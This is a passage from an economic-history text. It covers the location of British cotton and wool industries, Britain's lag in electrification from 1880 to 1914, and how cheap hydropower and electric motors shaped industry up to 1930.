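Crafts and Wolf found more steam engines where the rivers had been good for water power, as one would expect if sunk costs held mills in place. Places with 1% more dependable river flow had about 0.25% more steam engines in their cotton mills, after allowing for coal prices, market access and the other characteristics. Without those controls, the figure was 0.21%. Adding nearby cotton employment, to test whether mills stayed to be near other mills, reduced it only to 0.18%. Adding the number of water wheels reduced it to 0.07%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Crafts and Wolf conclude that good rivers had attracted investment in wheels, buildings and machinery, and that owners later added steam engines to what they had already built.

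That is plausible, but the same numbers have other possible explanations. A count of water wheels also roughly measures how much cotton industry a place had, including its trained workers and mechanics. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid find that medieval watermills and the skilled craftsmen who built and repaired them together shaped the location of English industry up to the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Mill owners may have stayed for the mechanics as much as for the buildings.

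Water could also have affected the use of steam directly. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”*, point out that many early engines pumped water back up to the mill pond to turn the wheel again, rather than driving machinery themselves. At least 213 engines in various British industries had worked this way by the start of the nineteenth century.

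Jonell and colleagues combined the 1838 returns with maps of river flow and slope to estimate how much of the available water power textile mills were using. No county used more than 14%, so a national shortage of water power cannot explain the switch to steam. But mills on the River Irwell and its tributaries, which flow through Manchester and the towns north of it, used about 40%. On some of the tributaries the share was over 100%, so the mills could not all have run at once. Steady power was also becoming more valuable because new laws limited working hours for women and children, so a mill that stopped for lack of water could no longer make up the time.

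Mill owners around Manchester could have moved to one of the many rivers with unused power. Jonell and colleagues argue that this was impractical because the workers, skilled craftsmen and markets were around Manchester. So the owners bought steam engines and stayed. Nearby coal then mattered mainly because it let an established industry keep growing there after it had outgrown the local rivers.

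This work also exposes a weakness in Crafts and Wolf's data. They measured rivers by their modern flow, which cities have altered by drawing off water and regulating the level. Jonell and colleagues estimate that using modern rainfall and temperatures overstates early nineteenth-century water power by about 12–13%.

American data follow individual mills over time, so they show more directly how much sunk costs mattered. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studied flour and lumber mills in the American censuses of 1850 to 1880. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered mills. Switching to steam cost an existing mill about two months' revenue, and about 90% of that came from water equipment that the owner could not easily resell.

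Only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, but this turnover did not spread steam quickly. Steam engines had high fixed costs, so many small new mills started with water, which was cheaper, and were then stuck with it as they grew. As a result, steam spread and output grew faster in counties with poor water power, where fewer mills had committed to water.

In Britain, areas with good rivers had more steam engines, but in America good rivers mainly delayed the use of steam, a better source of power. The difference is probably in the products. Flour and lumber were expensive to transport, so every area needed its own mills. Cotton goods were cheap to ship all over the world, so the industry could concentrate in Lancashire, where good rivers had brought it, and stay there.

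### The benefits of being near other mills

Sunk costs can explain why a mill stayed where it was for as long as its buildings lasted, but not why people kept building new mills in Lancashire for the rest of the century. Agglomeration benefits, the gains that firms get from being near similar firms, suppliers, workers and customers, are a better explanation. The strong effect of market access is only indirect evidence for them, because market access measures closeness to people in general. Another difficulty is that cotton had already been drawing people to Lancashire for some twenty years by 1801, the year Crafts and Wolf chose for their population figures so that the mills of 1838 could not have influenced them.

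Wages provide more direct evidence. Crafts and Wolf note on the economics website VoxEU that in the early twentieth century Lancashire's mills paid about a third more than the rest of Britain, six times as much as mills in Japan and nine times as much as mills in China. Lancashire still had about 46% of the world's spindles in 1903, the same share as in 1850. Mills that paid so much more could survive only if their workers produced more or their other costs were lower.

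There is evidence that their workers did produce more. Timothy Leunig's *A British industrial success* compared Lancashire with New England, another high-wage region, and found that Lancashire was more productive in cotton spinning in about 1900. He attributes this to intense competition among neighbouring firms and to longer production runs. *External economies of scale in the Lancashire cotton industry 1900 1950*, by Stephen Broadberry and Andrew Marrison, used workers' earnings to show that spinning and weaving benefited from concentration in particular districts. They also studied a merchant firm and argue that Lancashire's large community of merchants helped delay the loss of the industry to low-wage countries. Both studies cover a period long after 1838, when these benefits had had decades to build up, so they are better evidence for why the industry stayed in Lancashire than for why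 it went there.

Crafts and Wolf cannot settle that question either, because they have data for only one year. Some of their explanatory variables also partly result from the industry's success. For instance, coal became cheap in Lancashire as mine owners responded to growing industrial demand. The calculations for Manchester and Preston estimate what would have happened if the towns had lost an advantage in 1838, not how much of the industry was there because of the rivers and poor farmland of a century earlier.

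### Cotton in Lancashire and wool in Yorkshire

Like Lancashire, the West Riding of Yorkshire, across the Pennine hills, had cheap coal, fast streams and poor farmland. It had some cotton mills, but the West Riding, Cheshire and Derbyshire together had only 408, against 1,125 in Lancashire. The West Riding made woollen cloth instead. Sugden, Keibek and colleagues (2023), in *Adam Smith revisited*, used wills, court records and baptism registers to trace where cloth workers lived from about 1500. About 40% of the men in England's woollen industry lived in the West Riding by the mid-eighteenth century, and 75% did by 1817.

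Coal helped attract the woollen industry, but steam had little to do with it. The first steam-driven woollen mill in Leeds began work in 1792 or 1793, when the industry had been on the coalfield for centuries. Clothiers needed heat to wash, dry and dye wool, and cheap fuel also lowered the cost of living and therefore wages. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that manufacturers had kept mainly to the coal counties because of fuel's effect on wages.

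Lancashire specialised in fustian, a cloth with linen threads running one way and cotton threads the other, and had made it since the early seventeenth century. Crafts and Wolf cite the historian Mary Rose, who found that the districts that made fustian in the eighteenth century were almost exactly the ones that later had cotton mills. So a forecaster in 1780 could have seen from the coal and water that the Pennines were a good place for textiles, but could have predicted which side would get cotton only by looking at the existing trades.

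Durham and Northumberland had coal but neither a cotton nor a woollen industry. Sugden and colleagues attribute the decline of woollen cloth there to three causes: the region had relatively few suitable streams, the coal trade dominated the banks of the Tyne, and miners earned up to twice as much as farm labourers. A cotton mill would have faced the same obstacles, some of which came from the region's success in selling coal.

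An established industry can also move, as woollen cloth-making did when the West Riding grew partly at the expense of older centres. In 1700 Norwich was the third-largest city in England, and its prosperity depended on worsted, a cloth made from long, combed wool. The West Riding had made almost no worsted in the seventeenth century, but by 1784 it was making as much by value as Norwich. An editor's note to *John James on the Worsted Industry’s Migration to Yorkshire 1857* credits machines adapted from cotton, but these came too late to explain the West Riding's rise. The first worsted spinning mill opened in 1787, and mechanical spinning was not widespread until the 1820s.

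Sunk costs help explain why the worsted industry moved and cotton did not. Worsted workers spun and wove by hand, mostly at home, so an employer could move his business by giving the next order to workers elsewhere. The saving was also large because coal near Halifax cost about a sixth of what it cost in Norwich. Cotton masters in Lancashire had invested in mills, weirs and machinery, and their coal was already cheap. Even woollen production did not always move when costs differed greatly. Gloucestershire's industry held fairly steady through the eighteenth century because its clothiers made a fine broadcloth that other counties could not match.

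## Britain's slow start in electricity, 1880 to 1914

In 1882 Britain looked well placed to lead in electricity. It had cheap coal and long experience with steam engines, which drove the dynamos. The British physicist James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electricity and magnetism in the 1860s, and only Germany had comparable strength in science. Joseph Swan demonstrated an incandescent light bulb in Newcastle in December 1878, at about the same time as Thomas Edison in America. London had the world's largest capital market. In *Shorting the Future?* (2020), the economic historians William Kennedy and Robert Delargy agree that Britain started with considerable advantages in technology and markets. Yet by 1914 the leading electrical firms were American and German.

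Cheap coal was a weaker reason to expect a British lead than the science, the lamp or the capital market. The street lights of the early 1880s were arc lamps, in which a current jumps between two carbon rods, and running one for an hour took about 3.5 pounds of coal. Shiman (1993), in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, estimated what British companies should have been able to charge. He assumed that London coal was $1 a ton cheaper than New York coal, a bigger gap than the prices he quotes would justify. Even so, cheaper coal saved only 0.16 cents on an hour of light that cost a typical American city 5 cents. Lower British wages saved another 0.5 cents, so a British company should have been able to charge about 4.3 cents.

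### How far behind Britain fell

Shiman counts 25 central stations (power stations that sold electricity to the public) in Britain in 1889 and almost 2,000 in the United States in 1891, though America had less than twice Britain's population. He also reports that America had 235,000 arc lights in 1890, while British streets had 700. These figures exaggerate the gap in arc lighting, because the American one covers all arc lights and the British one leaves out the many inside factories and shops.

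By 1890 Britain trailed both America and Germany, after allowing for population, in electric lamps, power stations, exports and miles of electric railway and tramway, according to Kennedy and Delargy's working paper *Shorting the Future* (2011). The gap then widened. Four firms came to dominate electrical equipment manufacturing worldwide: General Electric and Westinghouse in America, and Siemens and AEG in Germany. The three largest electrical engineering firms operating in Britain after 1895 were subsidiaries of foreign companies. Britain was strong in telegraph cables, but C. A. Parsons was the only British company to become an important exporter of other electrical equipment.

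Britain also used less electricity per head than Tasmania, Sydney or Shanghai, according to a 1926 government report described in *Managing Change* (Hughes, 1977). So Britain kept up in invention for a while, but it did not lead in production, use or earnings.

### The collapse of Anglo-American Brush

Britain did not lack money for electricity. Kennedy and Delargy (2025) found in *The False Start* that 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the public in London in 1882, whereas Edison had raised only about £370,000 before 1886. They blame the slow start mainly on how the best-funded British firm used its money.

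In 1880 the Anglo-American Brush company bought the rights outside North America to the American inventor Charles Brush's arc-lighting system. It demonstrated the system widely and then sold regional rights to other companies, sixteen of which raised money from the public. Anglo-American Brush and these licensees accounted for nearly half of the £2.2 million.

In August 1882 the directors paid shareholders a 100% dividend, and themselves a bonus based on it. According to the 2025 paper, this used up all the cash that the licensees had paid for their rights. The working paper's figure is lower, at £268,000 in dividends that year out of £500,200 of licence money. Either way, the company paid out much of the money that the licensees expected it to spend on better generators and technical support.

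In December the directors revealed that the company had bank loans, and they demanded more money from shareholders to repay them. They could do this because Victorian investors often paid for shares in instalments and were legally liable for the rest. Most shareholders had paid only 40% of the price. The directors and their allies had issued themselves fully paid shares, so they owed nothing. By early 1884, shares on which investors had paid £8 were trading at £1.

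The damage spread to the rest of the industry. All but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation by the end of 1885, and their shareholders got back less than 10% of their money. Failing licensees sold their equipment cheaply, which took business from manufacturers. Anglo-American Brush could not sell equipment directly in the areas where it had sold the rights. Another firm, Maxim-Weston, tried to raise £24,300 in 1883 but got only £6,075. Robert Hammond had shown in 1882 that he could light three towns on the south coast, but he could not find financing after the crash and closed his company in 1885.

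This explains the middle of the 1880s well, although poor technology was also to blame. The Brush generator powered too few lamps to be cheap, and the company had bought the rights to an incandescent lamp that was inferior to Swan's and Edison's. Brush's own American company did not become a world leader either, and sold out to a rival, Thomson-Houston, in 1889. America could do without it because Edison, Thomson-Houston and Westinghouse were all building systems. The failure of one company hurt Britain badly because it had few companies of that quality.

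The company best placed to lead Britain's electrical industry was Siemens Brothers, the British branch of the German family firm. Its head, William Siemens, set up a public power station at Godalming in Surrey in 1881 and completed an electric railway in the north of Ireland in 1883. He died that November, and control passed to his elder brother Werner in Berlin, who told the British branch to concentrate on its profitable telegraph cables. Kennedy and Delargy wonder how Britain's industry would have developed if Werner had died first. Nobody can know, but no forecast based on national advantages could have allowed for William's death.

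Lack of money is a less convincing explanation for later failures, because investors were again willing to fund a manufacturer. Woodhouse and Rawson, a British maker of electrical equipment, raised £532,858 in cash in about four years after 1888, well over what Edison had raised before 1886. But the company performed poorly. It lost money on a failed scheme to light part of Paris and on badly managed contracts in Britain, and a patent dispute forced it to stop making lamps. Its shareholders obtained an order to wind it up in 1893.

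### The Electric Lighting Act

Many British businessmen blamed the law instead. Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882 to stop electricity companies from exploiting local monopolies as gas companies had done. A company that wanted to lay cables under the streets needed permission through the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce. After 21 years the local authority could force the company to sell its business for the second-hand value of its equipment, with no payment for future profits.

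The cost of this clause to an investor depends on how much less a distant loss matters than an immediate one:

value today = loss ÷ (1 + annual return)^years

If a company expected its business to be worth £100 more than its equipment when the clause took effect, it stood to lose that £100 after 21 years. At 6% a year, Kennedy and Delargy's estimate of the return on British shares, this was equivalent to losing about £29 at the start. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, which reduced the figure to about £9. The original clause was a real cost, but it would not have ruined a business that expected good profits in the meantime.

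Share prices in 1882 suggest that investors were not worried about the forced-sale clause in the Electric Lighting Act. The first draft of the bill, published in April, allowed companies only seven years before a forced sale, yet shares in Anglo-American Brush were rising sharply. They were falling in August, when the bill became law with a more generous term of 21 years. Kennedy and Delargy admit that their statistical test of this is fragile. They also point out that Brush's licensees abroad, where the Act did not apply, did just as badly as those in Britain.

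Companies could avoid the Act by hanging their wires over rooftops, because local authorities' powers under it covered only public streets. Two engineers, Arthur Holmes and John Vaudrey, did this in Liverpool. They set up a company in January 1883 with a nominal capital of £10,000 and supplied hotels, theatres and homes. The city bought the business for £405,000 in 1896, and investors earned 9.3% a year. Kennedy and Delargy calculate that fourteen companies that sold out to local authorities before 1914 earned an average of 11.1% a year, weighted by the money invested.

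Those returns show that the fears of 1882 were exaggerated, but the fears could still have discouraged investment. Most of the sales happened after electricity had proved profitable, and the figures cannot include companies that nobody dared to start. In 1884 no company was supplying electricity under the terms of the Act. When investors learned that Parliament was going to amend it, they formed many new supply companies, some of which had been waiting for the change. Kennedy and Delargy therefore now conclude that the Act inhibited investment without stopping determined entrepreneurs.

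The Act let local authorities obstruct electricity companies without requiring the authorities to supply electricity themselves. Brighton's council, for example, obtained permission to supply the town in 1883 and then did not use it. This power probably did more harm than the 21-year period before a forced sale, which Germany later considered an appropriate length. The Act applied only to supply in Britain, so it reduced the home market for British manufacturers but did not prevent them from exporting.

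### Cheap gas and paid-for steam engines

Gas companies already lit Britain's streets and buildings cheaply. In 1883 gas from London's largest supplier cost 79 cents per thousand cubic feet, at five dollars to the pound, while New Yorkers paid $2.25. The table uses Shiman's figures to compare gas and arc street lighting. A gas lamp burned about five cubic feet an hour, and cities typically replaced five gas lamps with one arc lamp. The arc lighting prices are his typical American price, though New York paid more, and his estimate of what a London company should have been able to charge.

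| | Price of gas per 1,000 cubic feet | Gas lamp, cents an hour | Arc light, cents an hour per gas lamp replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1882 | $2.25 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| New York, 1885 | $1.50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| London, 1883 | $0.79 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In 1882, electric light cost about the same as gas in New York but more than twice as much as gas in London. When the local council in Chelsea asked for bids, the price quoted for electric light was double its gas bill.

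Cheaper coal and labour explain only a small part of why gas cost less in London than in New York. Of the $1.46 gap, Shiman attributes 21 cents to coal and labour, 70 cents to higher profits in New York, and the remaining 55 cents to inefficiency and bribes. British law limited gas companies' dividends to 10% unless they cut their prices, and local authorities sold about a third of the gas. Because Britain had regulated gas well, it was harder for electric lighting to compete.

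Ian Byatt, who did the most to establish this explanation in *The British Electrical Industry, 1875–1914* (1979), thought parts of the lag were a rational response to British conditions. A town that could light its streets with gas for half the price had good reason to wait. Gas also remained popular with private customers. In 1892 the Liverpool Mercury reported that 2,600 of a London gas company's customers, under 1.25% of the total, used electric light, and that the company had gained more new customers than that in a single quarter.

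Demand for brighter light also mattered, not just price. In 1885 New York paid over three times as much for arc lighting as for gas because it wanted much more light, which almost no British city was willing to pay for. Gooday and Harrison Moore (2021) point out in *Networks of Power?* that customers of Edison's demonstration station at Holborn in London preferred gas even when Edison charged the same price, which he could do only by running at a loss. He closed the station after four years. Electricity was a luxury for those who could afford it, and some early users were aristocrats who generated their own at their country houses.

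Gas also improved in response to electricity. The Welsbach mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a gas flame, allowed gas to match electric light from the 1890s, according to National Grid. Gas companies also began selling gas for cooking and heating, and installed coin-operated meters for poorer households. The number of British gas customers tripled between 1890 and 1914. This helps explain why few British homes had electricity. It is less useful for explaining Germany's lead, because Shiman compares British gas prices only with American ones.

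Factories already ran on steam, and many owners had paid for their engines. As with the cotton masters and their water wheels, switching made sense only if running the old equipment cost more than buying and running the new. A cotton mill, where one large engine drove hundreds of similar machines all day, usually did better to keep its engine. Shipyards and engineering works had more to gain from electricity because their machines were scattered and often idle. The largest savings came when owners redesigned their factories around electric motors, as the next section describes.

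Byatt's argument is compatible with Kennedy and Delargy's. Waiting could be rational for a town council or a mill owner and still harm Britain's electrical manufacturers, who needed orders if they were to improve. A council comparing gas and electricity bills had no reason to consider that harm.

### London, Berlin and Chicago

Electricity was expensive in Britain partly because its power stations stood idle for most of the day. Generators cost a great deal to buy, and companies had to pay for them whether they ran or not:

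fixed cost per unit = yearly fixed cost of a kilowatt of capacity ÷ hours of use a year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kilowatt of capacity costs £10 a year. A station that sells only evening light might use it for 1,000 hours a year, which adds 2.4 pence to the cost of each unit of electricity. If the station also powers trams and factories during the day and uses it for 3,000 hours, the added cost falls to 0.8 pence per unit.

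In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared how three cities dealt with this. In Chicago, Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, bought rival companies and cut prices to attract as many customers as possible, from tram operators to ordinary households. In Berlin, one company, founded by the engineer Emil Rathenau, supplied the city under an agreement with the council. It sold mainly to large factories and transport and took little interest in poorer households. London's companies sold light at high prices to hotels, public buildings and the rich.

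London also had far too many suppliers. Shortly before the First World War it had about 65, by Hughes's count, with 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies of current. The consulting engineer Charles Merz had tried to replace them with a single system in 1904 and 1905. According to Hughes, London's local authorities, the vestries and parishes, saw a large system as a threat to their power because a supplier that crossed their boundaries would be hard for them to regulate or take over. They and other opponents had enough influence in Parliament to block Merz's bill.

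Local control did little harm at first. Early stations used direct current, which they could not send far without heavy losses, so a single district was about the right size. From the late 1880s, alternating current allowed one large station to transmit power cheaply at high voltage over a wide area. But until 1898 the law generally kept supply companies within municipal boundaries, and in 1889 an official committee severely restricted the engineer Sebastian de Ferranti, who planned to supply much of London from a large station at Deptford. Local government is therefore a good explanation for why British electricity was still expensive in 1914, but not for the slump of the mid-1880s.

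Newcastle had the kind of electricity system that London could have built. Merz's father was a founder of the Newcastle electricity company, and his uncle owned a shipyard. With support from the city's leading industrial families, Merz built a system that supplied the whole region, and by 1914 it was one of the best organised in the world. But the company bought much of its equipment from abroad, particularly from the American firm Thomson-Houston. Removing the political obstacles brought Newcastle cheap power, but it did not create a strong British electrical industry.

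### Why the manufacturers carried the lead

Electricity supply was a local business, so the Liverpool company could make good profits but could not sell its current in Berlin. Manufacturers could sell generators, motors and trams all over the world, and every sale helped pay for better designs and larger factories. To produce or earn the most from electricity, a country therefore needed strong manufacturers.

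American and German manufacturers also created demand for electricity. They realised that new uses would spread the cost of generators over more hours. In 1888 Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison, opened the first successful city electric tram system in Richmond, Virginia. Rathenau's company, AEG, soon obtained a licence to build the system in Germany. Competing American firms developed their own versions, and their work on trams led to better motors for factories. Manufacturers could also lend customers money to buy equipment. Siemens supported university teaching at Berlin-Charlottenburg and Darmstadt, and General Electric and Westinghouse did the same at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

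When large-scale supply began in Britain in about 1888, there were few capable British manufacturers, so each supply company or council put together its own system, often with a consulting engineer. These systems varied so much that British manufacturers could not standardise their products and make them cheaply in large numbers. Consulting engineers could do excellent work, as Merz did, but cautious councils usually asked them for something safe and small. Britain also had free trade, so experienced American and German firms could sell their equipment there or open subsidiaries. Kennedy and Delargy argue that Britain had only a brief chance to build firms that could compete with them, and lost it in 1882. That date may be too early, given how much money Woodhouse and Rawson raised later, but by the mid-1890s the foreign firms' lead in experience was very hard to make up.

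C. A. Parsons and Company, which Charles Parsons founded in 1889 to make steam turbines, was the exception. In a turbine, steam spins blades directly instead of pushing a piston back and forth, and turbines became the standard way to drive large generators. Parsons owned the whole company, so he did not need to raise money on the stock market, where investors had turned against electrical engineering after 1882. He also made one difficult component that power stations everywhere needed rather than complete electrical systems, so he depended much less on whether British towns wanted electric light. In Teece's terms, he could leave the complementary assets to others because his turbines were hard to copy. Turbines were also the part of the new industry closest to what British engineers already did best, which was building steam engines.

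## Cheap hydropower and the electric factory, 1890 to 1930

Between 1890 and 1930, cheap hydroelectricity drew a small group of energy-intensive industries to waterfalls in North America and Scandinavia. Most other industries had little reason to move, because power was a small part of their costs. They gained more from rebuilding their factories around electric motors than they could have from cheaper electricity. Even in places that did attract industry, the owners, and later the technology, were often somewhere else.

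### Industries that moved to the falls

In this period electricity was cheap only near the plant that generated it. In 1896 a line carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, twenty miles away, but the United States had very few miles of high-voltage line until the 1950s (Severnini 2014, *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams*).

In 1895 the Pittsburgh Reduction Company, later renamed Alcoa, became the first customer of the large new power station at Niagara Falls. It had been smelting aluminium near Pittsburgh with steam power. Edward Acheson moved his Carborundum Company to Niagara from Pennsylvania the same year. It made silicon carbide, a very hard abrasive, by heating sand and coke with an electric current. In 1897 another firm began making chlorine and caustic soda there from salt water.

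These industries used electricity to make the product itself, not just to turn machinery. In electrolysis, where a current splits a compound into its parts, chemistry fixes the electric charge that each kilogram requires:

electricity per kg = charge per kg × voltage ÷ share of the current that does useful work

Producing a kilogram of aluminium takes about 3,000 ampere-hours of charge. At 6 volts, with a fifth of the current wasted, that comes to about 22 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A kilogram of chlorine needs about a quarter of the charge and a lower voltage, so it takes 3 or 4 kWh. A kilogram of silicon carbide takes roughly 8 kWh.

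Electricity's share of cost depends on the price of the product as well as the power used to make it. Chlorine takes far less power than aluminium but is also far cheaper, so electricity today makes up roughly half of a chlorine plant's running costs and about a third of the cost of smelting aluminium. Electricity is also a large share of the cost of silicon carbide, because its furnaces run mainly on power, sand and coke.

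The power station at Bonneville Dam, on the Columbia River in the American north-west, shows how much the price of electricity mattered. According to Severnini, it sold power at 0.2 cents per kWh for 28 years from the late 1930s. Aluminium sold for about 37 cents a kilogram in 1940, so the electricity used to make it cost about 12% of its price at Bonneville's rate. At 1 cent per kWh, roughly what American industry paid on average, the electricity would have cost about 60%. The dam began commercial operation in 1938, and Alcoa bought land nearby in December 1939 and poured its first ingot the following September. Its rival Reynolds Metals opened a smelter in the region a year later. The government helped by underwriting Reynolds's plant, because it wanted aluminium for aircraft, but the price of power alone would have been enough to predict the location.

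### What people expected of Buffalo

Forecasters in the 1890s expected Niagara's hydropower to attract far more than the chemical plants that came. Nikola Tesla, whose alternating-current patents the power station used, predicted in 1896 that Buffalo and Niagara Falls would grow together into the greatest city in the world. King Camp Gillette, who later made his fortune from the safety razor, proposed in 1894 that most Americans should live in a single city near the falls, powered by them. William Love, a developer, began a canal to supply cheap power to factories in a new model city, but he ran out of money. A chemical company later filled the unfinished canal with waste.

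The town of Niagara Falls grew quickly, from about 19,000 people in 1900 to 75,000 in 1930. Buffalo grew more slowly, by 63% to 573,000, while the country's urban population more than doubled. Buffalo went from the eighth-largest American city to the thirteenth. Its largest new employer of those years, the Lackawanna steel company, had come for the lake port, where ships could deliver iron ore.

The forecasts were right about which industries would come but overestimated how many others would follow. An aluminium smelter employs few people for the large amount of power it uses. Customers for metal and grinding wheels did not need to be nearby, because railways could deliver the goods. Detroit, which had no waterfall, grew far faster than Buffalo by using these products to make cars.

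The leading firms were also controlled from outside the region. Alcoa had its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and that city's Mellon banking family financed both Alcoa and the Carborundum Company. Niagara therefore led in producing these materials, while much of the profit went to Pittsburgh. This mattered little to the United States as a whole because both places were American, whereas in Norway the owners were foreign.

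### Nitrogen from Norwegian waterfalls

Before 1914, Chilean saltpetre supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes publicised the fear that Chile's deposits would run out (Travis 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*). Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use it until it combines with another element, a step called fixation.

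The physicist Kristian Birkeland and the engineer Sam Eyde developed a way to fix nitrogen from the air in Norway in 1903. They blew air through an electric arc that a magnet had spread into a disc of flame two metres across. Some of the nitrogen and oxygen combined, and after rapid cooling the gas contained 2–3% nitric oxide. They turned the nitric oxide into nitric acid and then, with limestone, into fertiliser.

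*From the Birkeland–Eyde process towards energy-efficient plasma-based NOX synthesis* (Rouwenhorst, Jardali and colleagues, 2021) puts the process's electricity use at 2.4–3.1 megajoules per mole of nitrogen, or 48–62 kWh per kilogram. Before the First World War, nitrogen in the form of Chilean saltpetre cost very roughly 30 cents a kilogram. At 1 cent per kWh, the electricity alone would have cost nearly twice as much as the saltpetre nitrogen. At 0.2 cents, it would have cost a little over a third as much, so the process could be profitable only where electricity was exceptionally cheap.

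Norway had such sites. Commercial production at Notodden began in 1907, with power from a station five kilometres away that was then the largest in Europe. In 1911 the company, Norsk Hydro, opened a second works at Rjukan, beside the world's largest power station at the time. Rouwenhorst and colleagues say that the process first operated commercially at Niagara Falls, but Travis's detailed chronology places it in Norway. An American company had tried to fix nitrogen at Niagara with cheap hydropower, but according to Hydro's *On the brink of famine*, the equipment soon failed and the company gave up by 1904. The industry needed a working furnace as well as cheap power.

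Norway could not finance the industry on its own. *Learning from our history* (Reiten 2005), by Hydro's then chief executive, compares the 60–80 million kroner invested in the early works with the whole national budget at the time. The Swedish bankers Knut and Marcus Wallenberg backed the project, and Marcus became the first chairman. Most of the initial capital was French. Germany's leading chemical firm, BASF, was a partner from 1906 to 1911. When the partners disagreed over whose furnaces to install, they forced Eyde out.

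In 1909 foreigners owned 85% of the capital in Norway's chemical industry and 47% in electricity production, according to *Who Benefited from Industrialization?* (Leknes and Modalsli, 2020). Many Norwegians objected to foreigners buying the best waterfalls. A 1917 law restricted private and foreign ownership and required waterfalls to pass to the state after 60 to 80 years.

Norwegians still gained a good deal. Leknes and Modalsli compared municipalities that built hydroelectric plants between 1891 and 1920 with others, using the slope of the land and the flow of water to predict where plants would go. Employment shifted from farming to manufacturing faster in the hydropower municipalities. Unskilled manual workers there were more likely to move into skilled jobs, and the sons of unskilled workers were more likely to do better than their fathers. Hausman, Hertner and Wilkins found in *Global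 Electrification* that foreign companies were important in spreading electricity in its early years, but that domestic owners had almost entirely replaced them by the mid-1970s.

### How the arc process lost

BASF left the Norwegian partnership because it had a better way to fix nitrogen. The chemist Fritz Haber had shown how to combine nitrogen with hydrogen into ammonia at high pressure, and Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process. BASF opened the first plant at Oppau, on the Rhine, in 1913. Modern Haber-Bosch plants use 0.5–0.6 megajoules per mole, a quarter to a sixth of what the arc process needed. Early plants were much less efficient, but they took most of their energy from coke rather than electricity, so they did not need cheap hydropower.

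Better engineering could have narrowed the gap but not closed it. An arc heats the gas until its molecules break apart, and breaking every nitrogen and oxygen molecule takes 0.72 megajoules per mole of nitrogen fixed. Even a perfect furnace of this kind would therefore use more energy than a modern ammonia plant. The arc's product also came out heavily diluted with air, a problem that cheap power could not solve. Extracting it required enormous absorption towers, which made up over 40% of the capital cost and about 30% of the operating cost, according to a 1922 report cited by Rouwenhorst and colleagues.

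By the 1920s the arc process produced only about 7% of the world's artificially fixed nitrogen. Hydro tried to save the process by developing a furnace that worked under pressure. According to Hydro's *Research as driving force and inspiration*, small-scale trials went better than large-scale ones. The company had opened a research centre for 30–50 people in 1919, while IG Farben, the German group that absorbed BASF in 1925, had a research organisation of around 3,700.

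In 1927 Hydro gave up and made an agreement with IG Farben. IG Farben provided its ammonia technology in return for a quarter of Hydro's shares, control over the market for Hydro's output, and a promise that Hydro would not do equivalent research. IG Farben came to call the works its Norwegian supply plants. Hydro could hardly refuse a partner with customers abroad, because it sold only 5% of its production in Norway, according to its *Cooperation and market shares during the depression*.

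Cheap electricity was still useful after the change. Haber-Bosch plants need hydrogen, which Hydro could make by passing a current through water, while German plants made it from coke. By the modern figures, making ammonia this way takes about a fifth as much electricity as the arc did, so the same waterfalls could yield much more fertiliser. The depression soon hurt the market, and IG Farben guaranteed Hydro sales of at least 83,000 tonnes of nitrogen, nearly three times its output in the mid-1920s. Norway went on producing fertiliser, but for two decades it depended largely on Germany for the technology and the customers.

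In 1905, technical advantage would have correctly pointed to Norway as a place to make nitrogen fertilizer. It became a poor guide over the next twenty years because German chemists found a way to make fertilizer with far less electricity, which was scarce in Germany, much as engineers in coal-poor Cornwall had found ways to use less coal.

### Why most factories stayed where they were

Power was a minor expense for a typical manufacturer, often 1–3% of costs. Severnini estimates that in 1947, manufacturers in American counties with large dams built before 1950 paid about 45% less for electricity than those in otherwise similar counties. By the cost-share rule, moving to a county with such a dam would have cut costs by 13.5% for a smelter that spent 30% of its budget on power, but by only 0.9% for a machine shop that spent 2%.

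Electricity nevertheless changed ordinary factories profoundly, and the economic historians Warren Devine, in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), and Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), explain how. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceilings, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft or slipping belt could stop a whole department. Long shafts lost power to friction, so owners built factories with several floors and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine.

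The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts in place. In the 1890s some owners changed to "group drive", in which a separate motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. This cut friction and let a factory run one department without the others.

From about 1900, and much more widely in the 1920s, manufacturers put a motor on each machine, an arrangement Devine calls unit drive. They could then place the machines in the order the work passed through them. They no longer needed several floors, so they could put up lighter single-storey buildings. Removing the shafts made room overhead for cranes and better lighting. Workers could control the speed of each machine, and managers could move machines or extend the building without stopping production. Output per worker rose mainly because materials moved through the plant more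 smoothly, and the saving in power was a smaller benefit.

A factory could get these benefits almost anywhere with a reliable supply of electricity. By 1917 American electric utilities generated more power than industrial plants did for themselves, so a manufacturer in Ohio or New Jersey could usually buy electricity where it already had its workers and customers. The price of power at Niagara was therefore a poor predictor of where factories would adopt unit drive.

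### The forty-year delay and its critics

Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. According to David, electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until around 1920. Productivity in American manufacturing grew unusually fast during the 1920s, and David estimates that the spread of motors accounts for about half of the acceleration from the previous decade. This is the source of the claim that electricity took about forty years to produce large productivity gains.

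David attributes the delay mainly to the sunk cost of old multi-storey factories. Unit drive therefore spread first in fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway. Electricity was also expensive until utilities built large stations and regional networks. Architects, engineers and managers needed time to learn how to lay out a factory without shafts, which they could do only by building some.

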